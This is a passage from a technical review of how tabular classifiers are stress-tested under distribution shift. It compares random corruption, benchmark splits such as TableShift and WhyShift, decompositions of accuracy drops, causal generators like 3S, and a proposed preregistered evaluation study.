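Random corruption needs no causal graph or fitted equations, so mistakes in either can't distort the results. It also takes few resources and is easy to repeat. *Out in the Wild* (Papastergios and Gounaris, 2025) reports more than 10,000 experiments on 67 datasets with the foundation model TabPFN, run on a free computing service. Building and checking a causal model for each dataset would have been a much larger project. The paper also found that errors in some rows changed the model's internal representations of the clean rows, which makes sense for a model that takes in many rows together.

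Some of the corruption also resembles real faults. Papastergios and Gounaris multiplied numbers by 10, 100 or 1,000 to imitate unit-conversion mistakes, and swapped categories to imitate data-entry errors. Chuah and colleagues used replacement to represent false signals from laboratory instruments. Their use of Gaussian noise to represent instrument drift is less convincing, because drift tends to shift a whole batch of readings in the same direction, while independent noise shifts each reading separately.

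Whether the other columns should stay the same depends on where the change occurs. If a faulty cuff misreads blood pressure, the recorded number changes but the patient's kidneys don't, so a tester should alter only that column. If patients' blood pressure really rises, their kidney function and risk of disease may change too, and the tester needs a causal model to work out by how much. Random corruption and causal simulation can give the same result when a variable doesn't affect any others. In the toy hospital, for example, adding Gaussian noise to tested patients' results is the same as simulating a less precise laboratory test.

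Real databases can also contain rows with impossible combinations of values. If clerks sometimes enter test orders wrongly, some patients will have a result without an order, as happens after shuffling. The classifier that relies on the order column would then do worse than the one that ignores it, and a causal test that changed only the testing policy would not reveal the difference.

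## Comparison with benchmark splits

Random corruption and causal simulation both generate shifted data, whereas a benchmark split uses only observed rows. The tester chooses a variable, such as state, hospital, year or income group, that divides a dataset into domains, then trains a classifier on some domains and tests it on the others.

Suppose a dataset covers ten hospitals. The tester excludes two, holds out a random tenth of the rows from the other eight, and trains and tunes a classifier on what remains. The shift gap is the classifier's accuracy at the two excluded hospitals minus its accuracy on the held-out tenth. Ordinary overfitting can't explain a gap, because the tester used neither set of test rows for training or tuning.

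A split's main advantage over a causal model is that it includes every difference between the hospitals, including those nobody thought of. If one of the new hospitals uses different laboratory equipment, its test results will reflect this even if no column records the equipment.

Splits by place or time most closely resemble the data a deployed classifier will receive. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes TabReD, a benchmark that splits data by time because its creators regard all tabular data as inherently temporal. Splits by group are more hypothetical. One benchmark task splits people by race to test a diabetes classifier. The people are real, but few developers would plan to train on some races and deploy on others.

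### TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 tasks of this kind, each with two classes. They tuned 19 methods using only rows from the training domains. The methods included tree ensembles, neural networks and techniques designed for robustness. The table gives the gap for the best tree ensemble on eight of the tasks:

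| Outcome to predict | Variable that divides the rows | Shift gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity credit line | Outside estimate of risk | −22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | −11.2 |
| Patient dies in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
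| Diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Person votes for president | Region | −2.6 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

No method consistently beat ordinary tree ensembles. Some robustness techniques narrowed the gap in accuracy between the training domains and the new ones, but only by losing accuracy in the training domains. Methods that did well in the training domains also tended to do well in the new ones, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods.

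The gap was larger where P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, changed more (a correlation of about 0.7). The four tasks with the largest changes in P(Y) are the first four in the table. These aren't strictly label shifts, because dividing borrowers by a risk score changes what kind of borrowers they are as well as how many of them repay. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term loosely.

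We can't use TableShift to estimate how often classifiers perform worse in a new domain, because Gardner and colleagues included only datasets on which well-tuned models had a statistically significant gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance.

### What a split leaves out

A benchmark split tests a shift of one fixed size. If a classifier loses six points of accuracy on patients from a new admission source, the tester doesn't know how it would perform under a shift half as large, and so can't plot a robustness curve or find the breaking point. Adding more domains gives more results, but fifty states can't be ordered by size of shift on a single scale, because they differ in many ways at once.

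Benchmark splits may also lack the shift a deployer fears. If the hospital is about to introduce a cheaper test that no hospital in the dataset has, no split will contain that change, because the tester can only divide the same rows differently.

Finally, a split changes many variables at once. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital could come from older patients, a different testing policy, rarer disease or all of these, and each needs a different remedy. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how much each change contributed to a drop once they have measured it.

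### Dividing a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the features from changes in P(Y|X). Let P be the old distribution and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the classifier's error rates on rows with features x before and after the shift. Their method introduces a third distribution of the features, S, which favours values that are common both before and after:

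s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The increase in the error rate is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of having more of the familiar rows that were already difficult.
2. E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P], the effect of a changed relationship between features and outcome.
3. E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of rows that were rare or absent before.

To estimate these terms, the analyst trains a second classifier to predict which dataset a row comes from. Each row's weight is based on the estimated probability that it belongs to the other dataset, so rows that could have come from either count more than those that clearly belong to one.

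For example, suppose the toy hospital's crude classifier, which uses only test orders, is moved to a second hospital with the two changes combined earlier: only 10% of patients have the disease, and the cheaper test has raised the log-odds of an order by 1. Accuracy falls by 19.3 percentage points, from 73.1% to 53.8%.

| | No test | Test ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, first hospital | 50% | 50% |
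| Share of patients, second hospital | 46% | 54% |
| Share of patients, distribution S | 48% | 52% |
| Error rate, first hospital | 27% | 27% |
| Error rate, second hospital | 3% | 84% |

The first term is 0, because the error rate at the first hospital is the same with or without a test. With the mix of patients fixed at S, the error rate rises from 26.9% to 44.7%, so the second term is 17.8 points. The third term is the remaining 1.5 points. About 92% of the drop therefore comes from a change in P(Y|X).

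This is correct, but the hospital can't use it to work out what happened. The two mechanisms that changed were P(Y), the prevalence, and P(O|Y), the testing policy, and the method counts most of the effect of both as a change in P(Y|X).

To divide the drop between the two mechanisms, the analyst needs a causal graph and a rule for splitting their joint effect. If the prevalence changes first, it causes no drop, and the testing policy then causes all 19.3 points. If the testing policy changes first, it causes a drop of 4.1 points, and the prevalence then adds 15.2. The Shapley value averages each mechanism's effect over the two orders, which assigns 7.6 points to prevalence and 11.7 to testing. According to Cai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values to attribute changes in performance to different kinds of shift, but that method doesn't address rows that are common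 in one dataset and rare in the other.

Cai and colleagues tested their method on census data with shifts they had designed. In one test, they trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia without using education as a feature, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The three terms were 0.8, 6.3 and 1.4 points, so the method correctly attributed most of the drop to the change in P(Y|X). Adding education to the features restored accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

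A second test applied a model trained only on people aged 25 or under to the general population. This time the third term was 17.2 points and the other two were close to 0. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data instead contained people of all ages but too many young people, the first term rose to 2.0 points and the third fell to 5.2. In that case, reweighting the existing rows alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

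The method needs labelled rows from the new domain and enough overlap between the two sets of features. It also works only for measures that average a loss over rows, which rules out F1. By the same logic, it rules out the precision that Lafrance and colleagues used for their breaking point.

### How often P(Y|X) changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to a second benchmark, WhyShift. They trained more than 86,000 configurations of 22 methods on five datasets about income, health insurance, changes of address, taxi rides and road accidents. Most of the splits are between US states or between cities. The table shows the seven pairs they selected to illustrate different kinds of shift. The last column gives R² for the relationship between accuracy in the training domain and in the new one, across all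 the configurations:

| Task and domains | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
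| Public insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially by resampling Californians by age, because changes in P(Y|X) dominated most of the natural shifts they found.

The exact share of large drops due mainly to changes in P(Y|X) is uncertain. The paper's introduction puts it at 80% of 169 drops, while a later section gives 87.2%. The paper also uses 169 both for the number of pairs it covers and for the number with a drop of more than eight points, even though the New York pair lost only 6.4. Either percentage supports the main conclusion, at least for economic and traffic data.

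How much of a performance drop comes from P(Y|X) depends partly on which columns the dataset includes, so a changed P(Y|X) needn't mean that people behave differently. In the Puerto Rico case, the largest differences were among college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that language was involved, since Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking. Adding a column for English proficiency shrank the drop from about ten points to about two. The same column made no significant difference for a model moved from California to South Dakota.

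WhyShift seems to contradict TableShift, which found no clear relationship between performance gaps and concept shift. Part of the difference comes from how the two papers categorize shifts. TableShift relates gaps to changes in P(Y), which can result from changes in P(X), P(Y|X) or both, whereas WhyShift divides every performance drop between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X). The data are also split differently. Several of TableShift's largest gaps come from dividing people by a characteristic closely related to the outcome, such as credit risk, while most of WhyShift's come from moving to another place.

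The two benchmarks also differ on whether a good score in the training domain predicts a good score elsewhere. TableShift's correlation of 0.81 is pooled across all tasks, so it partly reflects that some tasks are easier than others in any domain. Someone choosing between classifiers for one task needs to know the relationship within that task, which was often weak in WhyShift.

In an August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the same research group (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extends the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of domains and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness still do no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and how its settings are chosen matter more than the set of shifts a robust method guards against.

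### Tabular foundation models

Newer models still perform worse in a new domain than in the training domain. Loza and colleagues tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks. Performance dropped most on predicting high blood lead in children, where the split was by household poverty, less on the credit-line task, and least on voting. Models that did better in the training domain also tended to do better in the new one, as in the original TableShift study.

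On the credit-line task, these models' ROC-AUC fell by at most 0.06, whereas the best tree ensemble in TableShift lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The two results come from different models and use different measures, and the choice of measure can affect whether a split looks harmless. ROC-AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks borrowers, so it can stay high when far fewer of them repay, while accuracy at a fixed threshold may fall sharply.

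Some of the finer conclusions are weakly supported. The credit-line task has only 278 test rows from the training domain, so the standard error for ROC-AUC is at least about 0.03, half the largest gap on any task. Loza and colleagues conclude that pretraining on real tables doesn't improve robustness, but they count Google's TabFM among the models pretrained on real data and elsewhere describe it as trained on synthetic tables.

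Nguyen and colleagues tested two of the same models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, on 14 datasets. Seven were ordinary tables, including data on heart disease, credit default and income, and the other seven were images and texts converted into numeric features. Their paper describes the losses of accuracy under shift as ranging from catastrophic to negligible. A developer therefore can't assume that a shift will do harm, which is why the paper concentrates on detecting the harmful ones.

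Developers have also begun to use causally generated shifts for training. Li and colleagues pretrain their model, TAFFY, on synthetic tasks, half of which can mix rows from up to four related environments. Their program creates these environments by resampling rows or changing the mechanisms of some features in a shared causal model. TAFFY had the best average rank on six collections of classification datasets, including OpenML-CC18 and TALENT. These collections test ordinary prediction, so the ranking isn't evidence that the training makes a model more robust to a new hospital or state.

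### Do causal features generalise better?

If causal mechanisms are stable, a classifier that uses only the causes of the outcome should do well in new domains. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They consulted published research to sort each task's features into groups. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the outcome, and the outcome does not plausibly influence them. "Arguably causal" features include these and others that might influence the outcome or for which the influence might run both ways. For diabetes, the first group contained 4 of the 25 features (education, former smoking, sex and marital status) and the second 17. Six more, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

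They then trained a wide range of models on each group. In all 16 tasks, the best model with all the features was more accurate than the best with only causal features, both in the training domain and in the new one. Its accuracy also fell no more between domains than that of the causal model. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Causal training methods did no better than standard ones, and causal discovery algorithms such as PC either failed to run or selected features that did no better. Reclassifying single features didn't change the results.

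The toy hospital shows why discarding features can reduce accuracy. Test orders and results are both effects of disease, so a classifier limited to causes would have no features to use. It would be right half the time under every testing policy, which is stable but no better than guessing. The crude classifier is right 73% of the time, and 61% after the large increase in testing described earlier. Its accuracy drops to 50% only when test orders carry no information, and below 50% only if doctors test healthy patients more often than sick ones.

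Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory. The theory guarantees that a model based on causes has the smallest worst-case error if the features include all the direct causes, the mechanism for the outcome stays fixed, and the other variables may change without limit. Their results suggest that real datasets rarely meet these conditions. Causes are missing, and most shifts are too mild for the guarantee to make up for the accuracy lost by leaving out non-causal features.

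Their study is strong evidence against selecting causal features to make classifiers robust. It is much less relevant to using causal scenarios as tests, because a scenario does not restrict which features a classifier may use. For example, the crude classifier relies entirely on an effect of the disease, and the scenarios measure the consequences of that reliance. A scenario also does not require the outcome's mechanism to be stable. The Self Help scenario, for instance, changes the mechanism for seeking treatment.

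The study is more worrying for anyone who has to draw the causal graph. After reading the medical literature on diabetes, one of the most studied diseases, Nastl and Hardt were confident about four causes. For 13 other features, the influence was uncertain or could run both ways, and a graph without cycles can't include both directions. In the intensive-care tasks, they were confident about 5 of 7,491 features.

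In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) looked at three of the tasks where causal features had done worst in comparison. They found that many features labelled causal or arguably causal had the least stable relationships with the outcome, and concluded that the labels were wrong or that the datasets omit common causes. A third possibility is that even a correctly labelled cause became a better or worse predictor on its own because another cause became more common. The theory guarantees stability only when all the causes are known together.

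Machlanski and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which the relationship between the outcome and the supposedly non-causal features reversed in the test data. The model with only the causal feature was the better one with this reversal and the worse one without it. However, their equation generates the outcome from both kinds of feature, so the simulation compares stable features with unstable ones rather than causal with non-causal ones. Data from several domains can help establish whether a feature is stable, even if its causal role is in doubt.

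### Using splits to design scenarios

A benchmark split can provide evidence about which mechanisms actually change and by how much, which is what a scenario most often lacks. To get this evidence, the analyst fits the same causal equations separately in each domain and compares them.

In the two-hospital example, the second hospital's records would show 100 sick patients per 1,000, 88 of whom had the test, and 900 healthy patients, 450 of whom had it. A logistic regression for test orders gives an intercept of 0 and a weight for disease of about 2.0, compared with −1.0 and 2.0 at the first hospital. The analyst can see that the prevalence and the intercept differ between the hospitals but the weight is about the same, and can plan scenarios accordingly.

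The split shows only the accuracy after both changes, 0.54. With the fitted equations, the analyst can change one mechanism at a time, or hold the prevalence at 10% and raise δ, the shift in the intercept, from 0 to 1 in small steps. Accuracy falls below 0.60 at a δ of about 0.7, when doctors test 47% of patients. A hospital where the disease is rare and doctors test 40% of patients would know that its testing rate could still rise somewhat before accuracy fell below 0.60.

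With more domains, the analyst can set a plausible range for each shift. WhyShift's income data cover 51 domains, so the analyst could fit an income equation in each and measure how much each weight varies beyond sampling error. A scenario that halves a weight is easier to defend if the weight is that low in some domains.

Missing variables can also mislead this procedure. Without a column for English proficiency, the weight for education might appear to differ between California and Puerto Rico, and the analyst would then simulate a change in education's effect on income. A large P(Y|X) term in the decomposition is a reason to look for a missing column before changing the income equation. Once the column is in the graph, the analyst can vary the share of people who speak English well and keep the equation fixed.

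Differences between places are also an imperfect guide to change over time. Two hospitals may have developed their testing policies separately over decades, and those policies may differ by more than either would change in a year. For a classifier that will be used at only one hospital, that hospital's records from successive years would give a more relevant range of variation.

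## Whether results on generated data hold on real data

In the Self Help scenario, XGBoost's precision falls to 0.69 when work interference has half its usual influence on treatment. That figure comes from data on generated employees, and it could be wrong for real ones for two reasons. The generated rows may differ from those the stated shift would produce, which is generator error. The shift that happens may also differ from the stated one, which is scenario error. Measuring either error requires real data from before and after a shift.

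### Tests on tabular data

The most direct evidence for tabular data comes from 3S Testing, which trains a generator on real test rows and gives chosen columns a new distribution. To check its estimates, van Breugel and colleagues shifted the distribution of one column at a time in five real datasets, including Adult (census incomes) and SEER (US prostate cancer patients). They compared a classifier's estimated accuracy from generated rows with its accuracy on a much larger set of real rows with the same shift.

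They also tried two ways of shifting the small test set directly. Mean-shifting moves the values of one column and leaves the others alone. Rejection sampling draws real rows at random and keeps mostly those that are common under the new distribution. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dataset | 3S | Mean-shifting | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
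| Adult | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Support | 2.0 | 19.3 | 25.1 |
| Bank | 5.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| Drug | 5.6 | 18.5 | 20.1 |
| SEER | 2.7 | 3.3 | 20.0 |

Mean-shifting beat 3S only for large downward shifts in SEER, where its error was 2.6 points against 5.5 for 3S. Rejection sampling does badly on a small test set because few rows lie where the shifted distribution is dense, so it reuses the same ones repeatedly.

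This experiment measures only generator error. Van Breugel and colleagues created the larger comparison set by rejection sampling too, which guarantees that the other columns keep their original relationship to the shifted column. 3S assumes that this relationship stays the same, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when it changes.

In the second experiment, the researchers could check their estimates against real data. They trained classifiers on American patients from SEER to predict who would die, then estimated the classifiers' accuracy on British patients from the CUTRACT dataset. The average error in these estimates was 0.023 for 3S, 0.180 for rejection sampling and 0.258 for the unchanged American test set. Three methods that had the British patients' complete features, but not their outcomes, had errors between 0.201 and 0.249. (The stated averages for the rival methods are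 slightly higher than the averages across the seven classifiers listed, but the methods rank the same either way.) 3S also ranked the classifiers in the same order as the British data did.

An error of two percentage points across two countries is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. 3S had information about up to four of the eight features among the British patients: age, PSA (a blood marker), treatment and cancer stage. With age alone, its estimate was poor. The researchers also balanced both datasets so that half of the patients in each had died, although 94% of the American patients in the full data survived. This removed any difference in death rates between the countries, which would have affected precision.

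The result also depends on the data, because 3S excludes concept shift and can do well only if outcomes keep the same relationship to the features that the tester knows about. That seems to have been roughly true of prostate cancer in the two countries. But in the WhyShift benchmark, most large drops in accuracy on economic and traffic data came mainly from changes in P(Y|X), and 3S would probably have missed them. In a smaller experiment with Covid-19 patients from the south and north of Brazil, as with the cancer data, 3S came closer than its rivals, and its estimates improved as it received more information about the north.

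### Tests on images

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a causal generator, but for medical images. Their generator encodes a chest X-ray as a set of hidden variables, changes the recorded scanner or patient sex, and decodes the image again. When the scanner is changed, the anatomy should stay nearly the same, but the image should look as if another machine had taken it.

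They trained pneumonia classifiers on images from one scanner manufacturer, or from one sex, and measured how average precision (a summary of the trade-off between precision and recall) changed on generated images and on real ones from the other group. They matched the real images by age and pneumonia status so that a different mix of patients couldn't explain the change. For comparison, they applied five classical perturbations, such as blur and higher contrast. They also ran an experiment on mammograms, using classifiers that grade breast density.

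| Shift | Correlation with real change: generated / best classical | Rank agreement: generated / best classical | Right direction, generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.13 | 100% |
| Sex | 0.85 / about 0.47 | 0.70 / at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 / lower | 0.53 / lower | 96% |

The generated images clearly tracked real changes better than blur or contrast did. It is less certain that a hospital could use them to choose which classifier to buy. Rank agreement, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs that both kinds of data put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The scanner experiment had 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the shift, which makes 153 pairs. Performance fell on Philips images and rose on images from the other manufacturer. A test that captured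 only this difference would correctly order all 81 pairs with one classifier from each group. If it ordered the remaining 72 at random, τ would be 81/153, or 0.53, slightly above the actual 0.49. The scanner result is therefore no evidence that generated images can rank classifiers facing the same shift. The figures for sex and for the combined shift are higher than the pairs between groups alone could produce, so some of the ranking within groups was right too.

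The size of the change was harder to predict than its direction. On Philips images, the average error was 0.017, compared with 0.041 to 0.045 for the classical methods. On images from one older mammography scanner, it was 0.031, hardly better than the classical methods' 0.033 to 0.040, because the generated images underestimated the drop in performance.

Stammel and colleagues had also trained the generator on images from every scanner and both sexes, though without the diagnoses, so its training data included the kind of image it had to produce. They therefore limit their conclusion to shifts that the generator's training data already represent. A hospital in the same position would have records from a few clinics that already use the new laboratory test.

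Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, a 2026 conference paper, use a causal graph differently. They start with images that several distortions affect at once and estimate how much each cause of distortion lowers accuracy:

effect of V = E[M | do(V = 1)] − E[M | do(V = 0)]

M is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and do(V = 1) means setting V to 1 by intervention. The graph determines which other factors the analyst must hold constant. In ten simulated settings with five distortions each, the estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, a moderate error given that the average effect was about five points. The effects also depended on the setting. One kind of noise lowered the accuracy of a ResNet50 network by 29 points on its own, but by only 7 and 12 points in two settings with other distortions. A tester who applies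 one distortion at a time could therefore badly misjudge its importance.

All the distortions in that paper were computer-generated. Drenkow and colleagues explain that public image collections lack the necessary information about camera settings.

Both studies concern images, and their success may not carry over to tables. A new scanner changes how an X-ray looks but not whether the patient has pneumonia, so the real diagnosis remains valid for the generated image. In Self Help, the altered equation produces the class itself, so an error in the equation leads to errors in the labels used to score the classifier. The nearest equivalent for a changed mechanism in a table is the sepsis study by Subbaswamy and colleagues. Its estimate roughly held at one other hospital, but it came from selected real rows, not generated ones.

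### Weak points of a causal generator

#### Hidden common causes

Records from one place can't rule out hidden common causes or, as *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* points out, even establish that an equation is causal. Records from several places can help. Suppose that unrecorded frailty again accounts for the whole link between disease and test orders. Let 90% of frail patients and 10% of the others have the disease, and let doctors test 79% of the frail and 21% of the others. If half of all patients are frail, this reproduces the toy hospital exactly, apart from rounding. Hospitals with a different share of frail patients would record these figures:

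| Frail patients | Prevalence | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 67% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 70% | 66% | 76% | 33% |

These hospitals differ in only one way, but an analyst without data on frailty would conclude that both the prevalence and the testing policy differ. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) uses such joint changes as a diagnostic. If mechanisms change independently, variables whose equations change together across many pairs of places probably share a hidden cause or are linked by how rows enter the dataset.

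#### Wrong graphs

Drenkow and colleagues tested how much a wrong graph matters by deleting or adding up to four arrows. Deletions increased the error by at most 0.44 points on average, and additions by at most 0.04. This is reassuring, especially since four arrows is a large share of a graph with only five variables. But they didn't reverse any arrows, and they used the graph only to choose which factors to hold constant, whereas a generator uses it to produce every row. In the toy hospital, reversing one arrow changed the precision after the shift from 0.64 to 0.73. None of the alternative OSMI graphs reversed the arrow that the scenario weakened.

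#### Simple equations

A weighted sum can't represent a relationship that holds only for some people, such as work interference that matters only for employees with good insurance. A partial remedy is to estimate the change in performance from generated data and the starting level from real data. Suppose a classifier's precision is 0.80 on real rows, 0.77 on unshifted generated rows and 0.70 on shifted generated rows. The better forecast for shifted real rows is then 0.80 − (0.77 − 0.70) = 0.73. This works if the error in the equations affects both generated scores about equally, which is more likely for a small shift.

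More flexible generators also make errors. Van Breugel and colleagues used three of them to estimate accuracy for each of the five racial groups in Adult, without any shift. CTGAN's estimates were within 3 points for four groups but off by 17.6 for the second largest. Estimates from a normalizing flow, which turns noise into rows through reversible steps, were off by 16 to 27 points, and those from a variational autoencoder by 24 to 38. All three generators had the same training settings, which may have suited CTGAN best. The reported spread for CTGAN's 17.6-point error was only 0.3 points, so a tester who repeated the procedure would have seen similar estimates and had no warning of the error.

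#### Scenarios outside the data

The same problem affects large shifts. Van Breugel and colleagues found that when a group had fewer than ten rows, the spread between their generators gave accuracy intervals 0.1 to 0.2 wide. They advise collecting more data in such cases. Disagreement between generators is a useful warning, but generators that share a wrong assumption will agree with one another. If no hospital has tested 90% of its patients, the generated results for that policy depend only on the shape of the equation. A pilot would provide better evidence. The hospital could introduce the cheaper test in one ward, compare the new rows with the generated ones, and correct the equation before extending the scenario to the other wards.

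#### Shared blind spots

A generator and a classifier that learn from similar rows can miss the same pattern. Suppose a third of patients have low blood pressure, a third normal and a third high, and their risks of disease are 60%, 20% and 60%. The best-fitting straight line through these risks is flat, so a generator with a linear equation gives everyone a risk of 47%, and a linear classifier labels everyone healthy. The classifier's accuracy is 0.53 on both real and generated rows, so the model passes the acceptance check that compares the two.

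If the share of patients with low blood pressure rises to 60%, with 20% in each of the other groups, the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.48 on real rows but stays at 0.53 on generated ones, so the tester would report that the classifier is robust. A decision tree that labels both extremes "sick" would fail the same check, with an accuracy of 0.67 on real rows and 0.49 on generated ones. It therefore makes sense to run the check with classifiers as different as possible from the one under test. Training the generator on separate rows, as in 3S, prevents it from copying the same chance patterns, but doesn't help if the hospital never recorded the variable that matters.

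### A few changes or many

Even a perfect generator would be of limited use if real shifts don't resemble the scenarios. Scenarios that change one mechanism rely on the conjecture that real shifts usually change only a few mechanisms at once. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf et al., 2021) calls this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis.

The argument for it is largely physical. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a child who chooses where a ball starts, X, and a device that measures its speed, Y. An older child tends to choose higher starting positions, which changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). To change P(Y) but not P(X|Y), someone would have to replace the child and adjust the measuring device in just the right way.

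Much of the later work assumes the hypothesis instead of testing it. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) chooses between possible graphs by counting how many conditional distributions change between environments under each one. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which analyses social surveys, gives each mechanism a low prior probability of changing. If such methods succeeded, that would support the hypothesis only indirectly.

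Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many real shifts are the sum of numerous small, random changes that affect everything, including P(Y|X). Their model divides all possible rows into m cells of equal probability and multiplies the probability of each cell by a random weight W with an average of 1. For a dataset of n rows, the average of any quantity f then varies around its original value with a variance of approximately

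(1/n + κ²) × Var(f), where κ² = Var(W)/m

The term 1/n is sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The term κ² is the strength of the shift, which more data does not reduce. With κ = 0.02, a prevalence of 50% would typically move by 0.02 × 0.5, or one percentage point. Within a group that makes up a share p of all patients, the typical movement is larger by a factor of 1/√p. In a group that makes up 1% of patients, the same prevalence would typically move by about ten points.

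The model predicts that standardised differences between two datasets, measured for many quantities, will follow a normal distribution that is wider than sampling error allows. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found this pattern in gene activity across human tissues. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, found it in a table of daily sales of 50 items at ten stores, though they report that the model only partly captures the shifts in some of their datasets. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) used random shifts to predict outcomes for asylum seekers in the Netherlands and for children in a US education programme, and its method did substantially better than the standard one in both cases. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), which also builds on the model, calls it a strong assumption and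 cites replication studies as support. Replications suit the model because teams that follow the same protocol still differ in many small ways.

This evidence shows that some shifts look dense, but it doesn't establish that many causal mechanisms changed. The gene study examined products of randomly paired genes. In the sales data, Zhang and Rothenhäusler first combined the columns into uncorrelated mixtures, and a change in one mechanism can affect several of these mixtures. A single hidden change can also look like several changes, as it did with frailty.

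A shift that looks dense in the recorded columns may be sparse in a fuller table. Jeong and Rothenhäusler used Californian data to predict incomes in other US states, then added rows from Puerto Rico to the training data. The added rows made the predictions worse when all rows had equal weight or were weighted by their features, as we would expect if P(Y|X) differed between the two sources. Giving each source a single weight kept the error low. But the WhyShift study traced most of the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico to one missing column, proficiency in English.

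Both kinds of shift probably occur together. A new testing policy is one large, identifiable change that happens alongside small changes in staff, patients and record-keeping. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) develops statistical methods for such combinations. A tester could allow for both by estimating κ from two uneventful years of hospital records and using it to draw a band around the robustness curve. With κ = 0.02, an accuracy of 0.73 would typically vary by 0.02 × √(0.73 × 0.27), or 0.9 percentage points. Variation of this size wouldn't hide the damage from the cheaper test, but it would make a breaking point quoted to two decimal places meaningless.

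### A study that could settle the question

The most convincing evidence would come from scenarios that testers register before a classifier goes into use and score when the true classes arrive. Such a study could work as follows:

1. The testers freeze the classifier and the causal model. They publish a robustness curve for every scenario, with its plausible range and failure threshold.
2. For each scenario, they state how they will measure the shift size from later records.
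3. They register rival forecasts from the held-out score, random corruption, reweighting and a generator such as 3S.
4. The classifier runs silently, without showing its output to staff. Otherwise doctors might act on a prediction and prevent the outcome it predicted.
5. When the true classes are known, independent analysts fit the same equations to the new rows and measure which mechanisms changed and by how much. They then compare the forecast for that shift with the actual performance.

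The last step separates generator error from scenario error. Suppose the hospital registers the cheaper-test scenario, and a year later doctors order the test for 62% of patients. If nothing else has changed, δ is about 0.6 and the registered curve gives a specificity of 0.60. If the specificity measured against the true classes is 0.56, the generator error is 0.04, while the held-out score of 0.73 is off by 0.17. If the laboratory has also changed its equipment and no scenario covered that, the analysts record a scenario error. They should count every damaging shift that nobody registered, because an accurate curve for one shift doesn't show how the classifier performs under another.

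A study would need more than one hospital, because it takes about 25 independent shifts to distinguish a method that predicts the direction of change 80% of the time from a coin toss (with a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level). Each shift also needs enough rows. When precision is near 0.7, a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,100 patients whom the classifier labels positive. Testing several classifiers at every site would show whether the forecasts can rank them under the same shift, which the X-ray scanner experiment left open. The fitted equations would also provide evidence on how sparse or dense the shifts are. With enough data every weight will differ a little, so the useful measure is how much of the change in performance comes from the one or two mechanisms that changed most.

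An easier version could use existing data. Organisers could give testers labelled rows from one US state and a short description of another, collect their forecasts, and then reveal the second state's outcomes. But the testers may already know what happened. Anyone who now writes a scenario for hospital admissions in 2020 will think of a pandemic, but few people would have registered a pandemic scenario in 2019.
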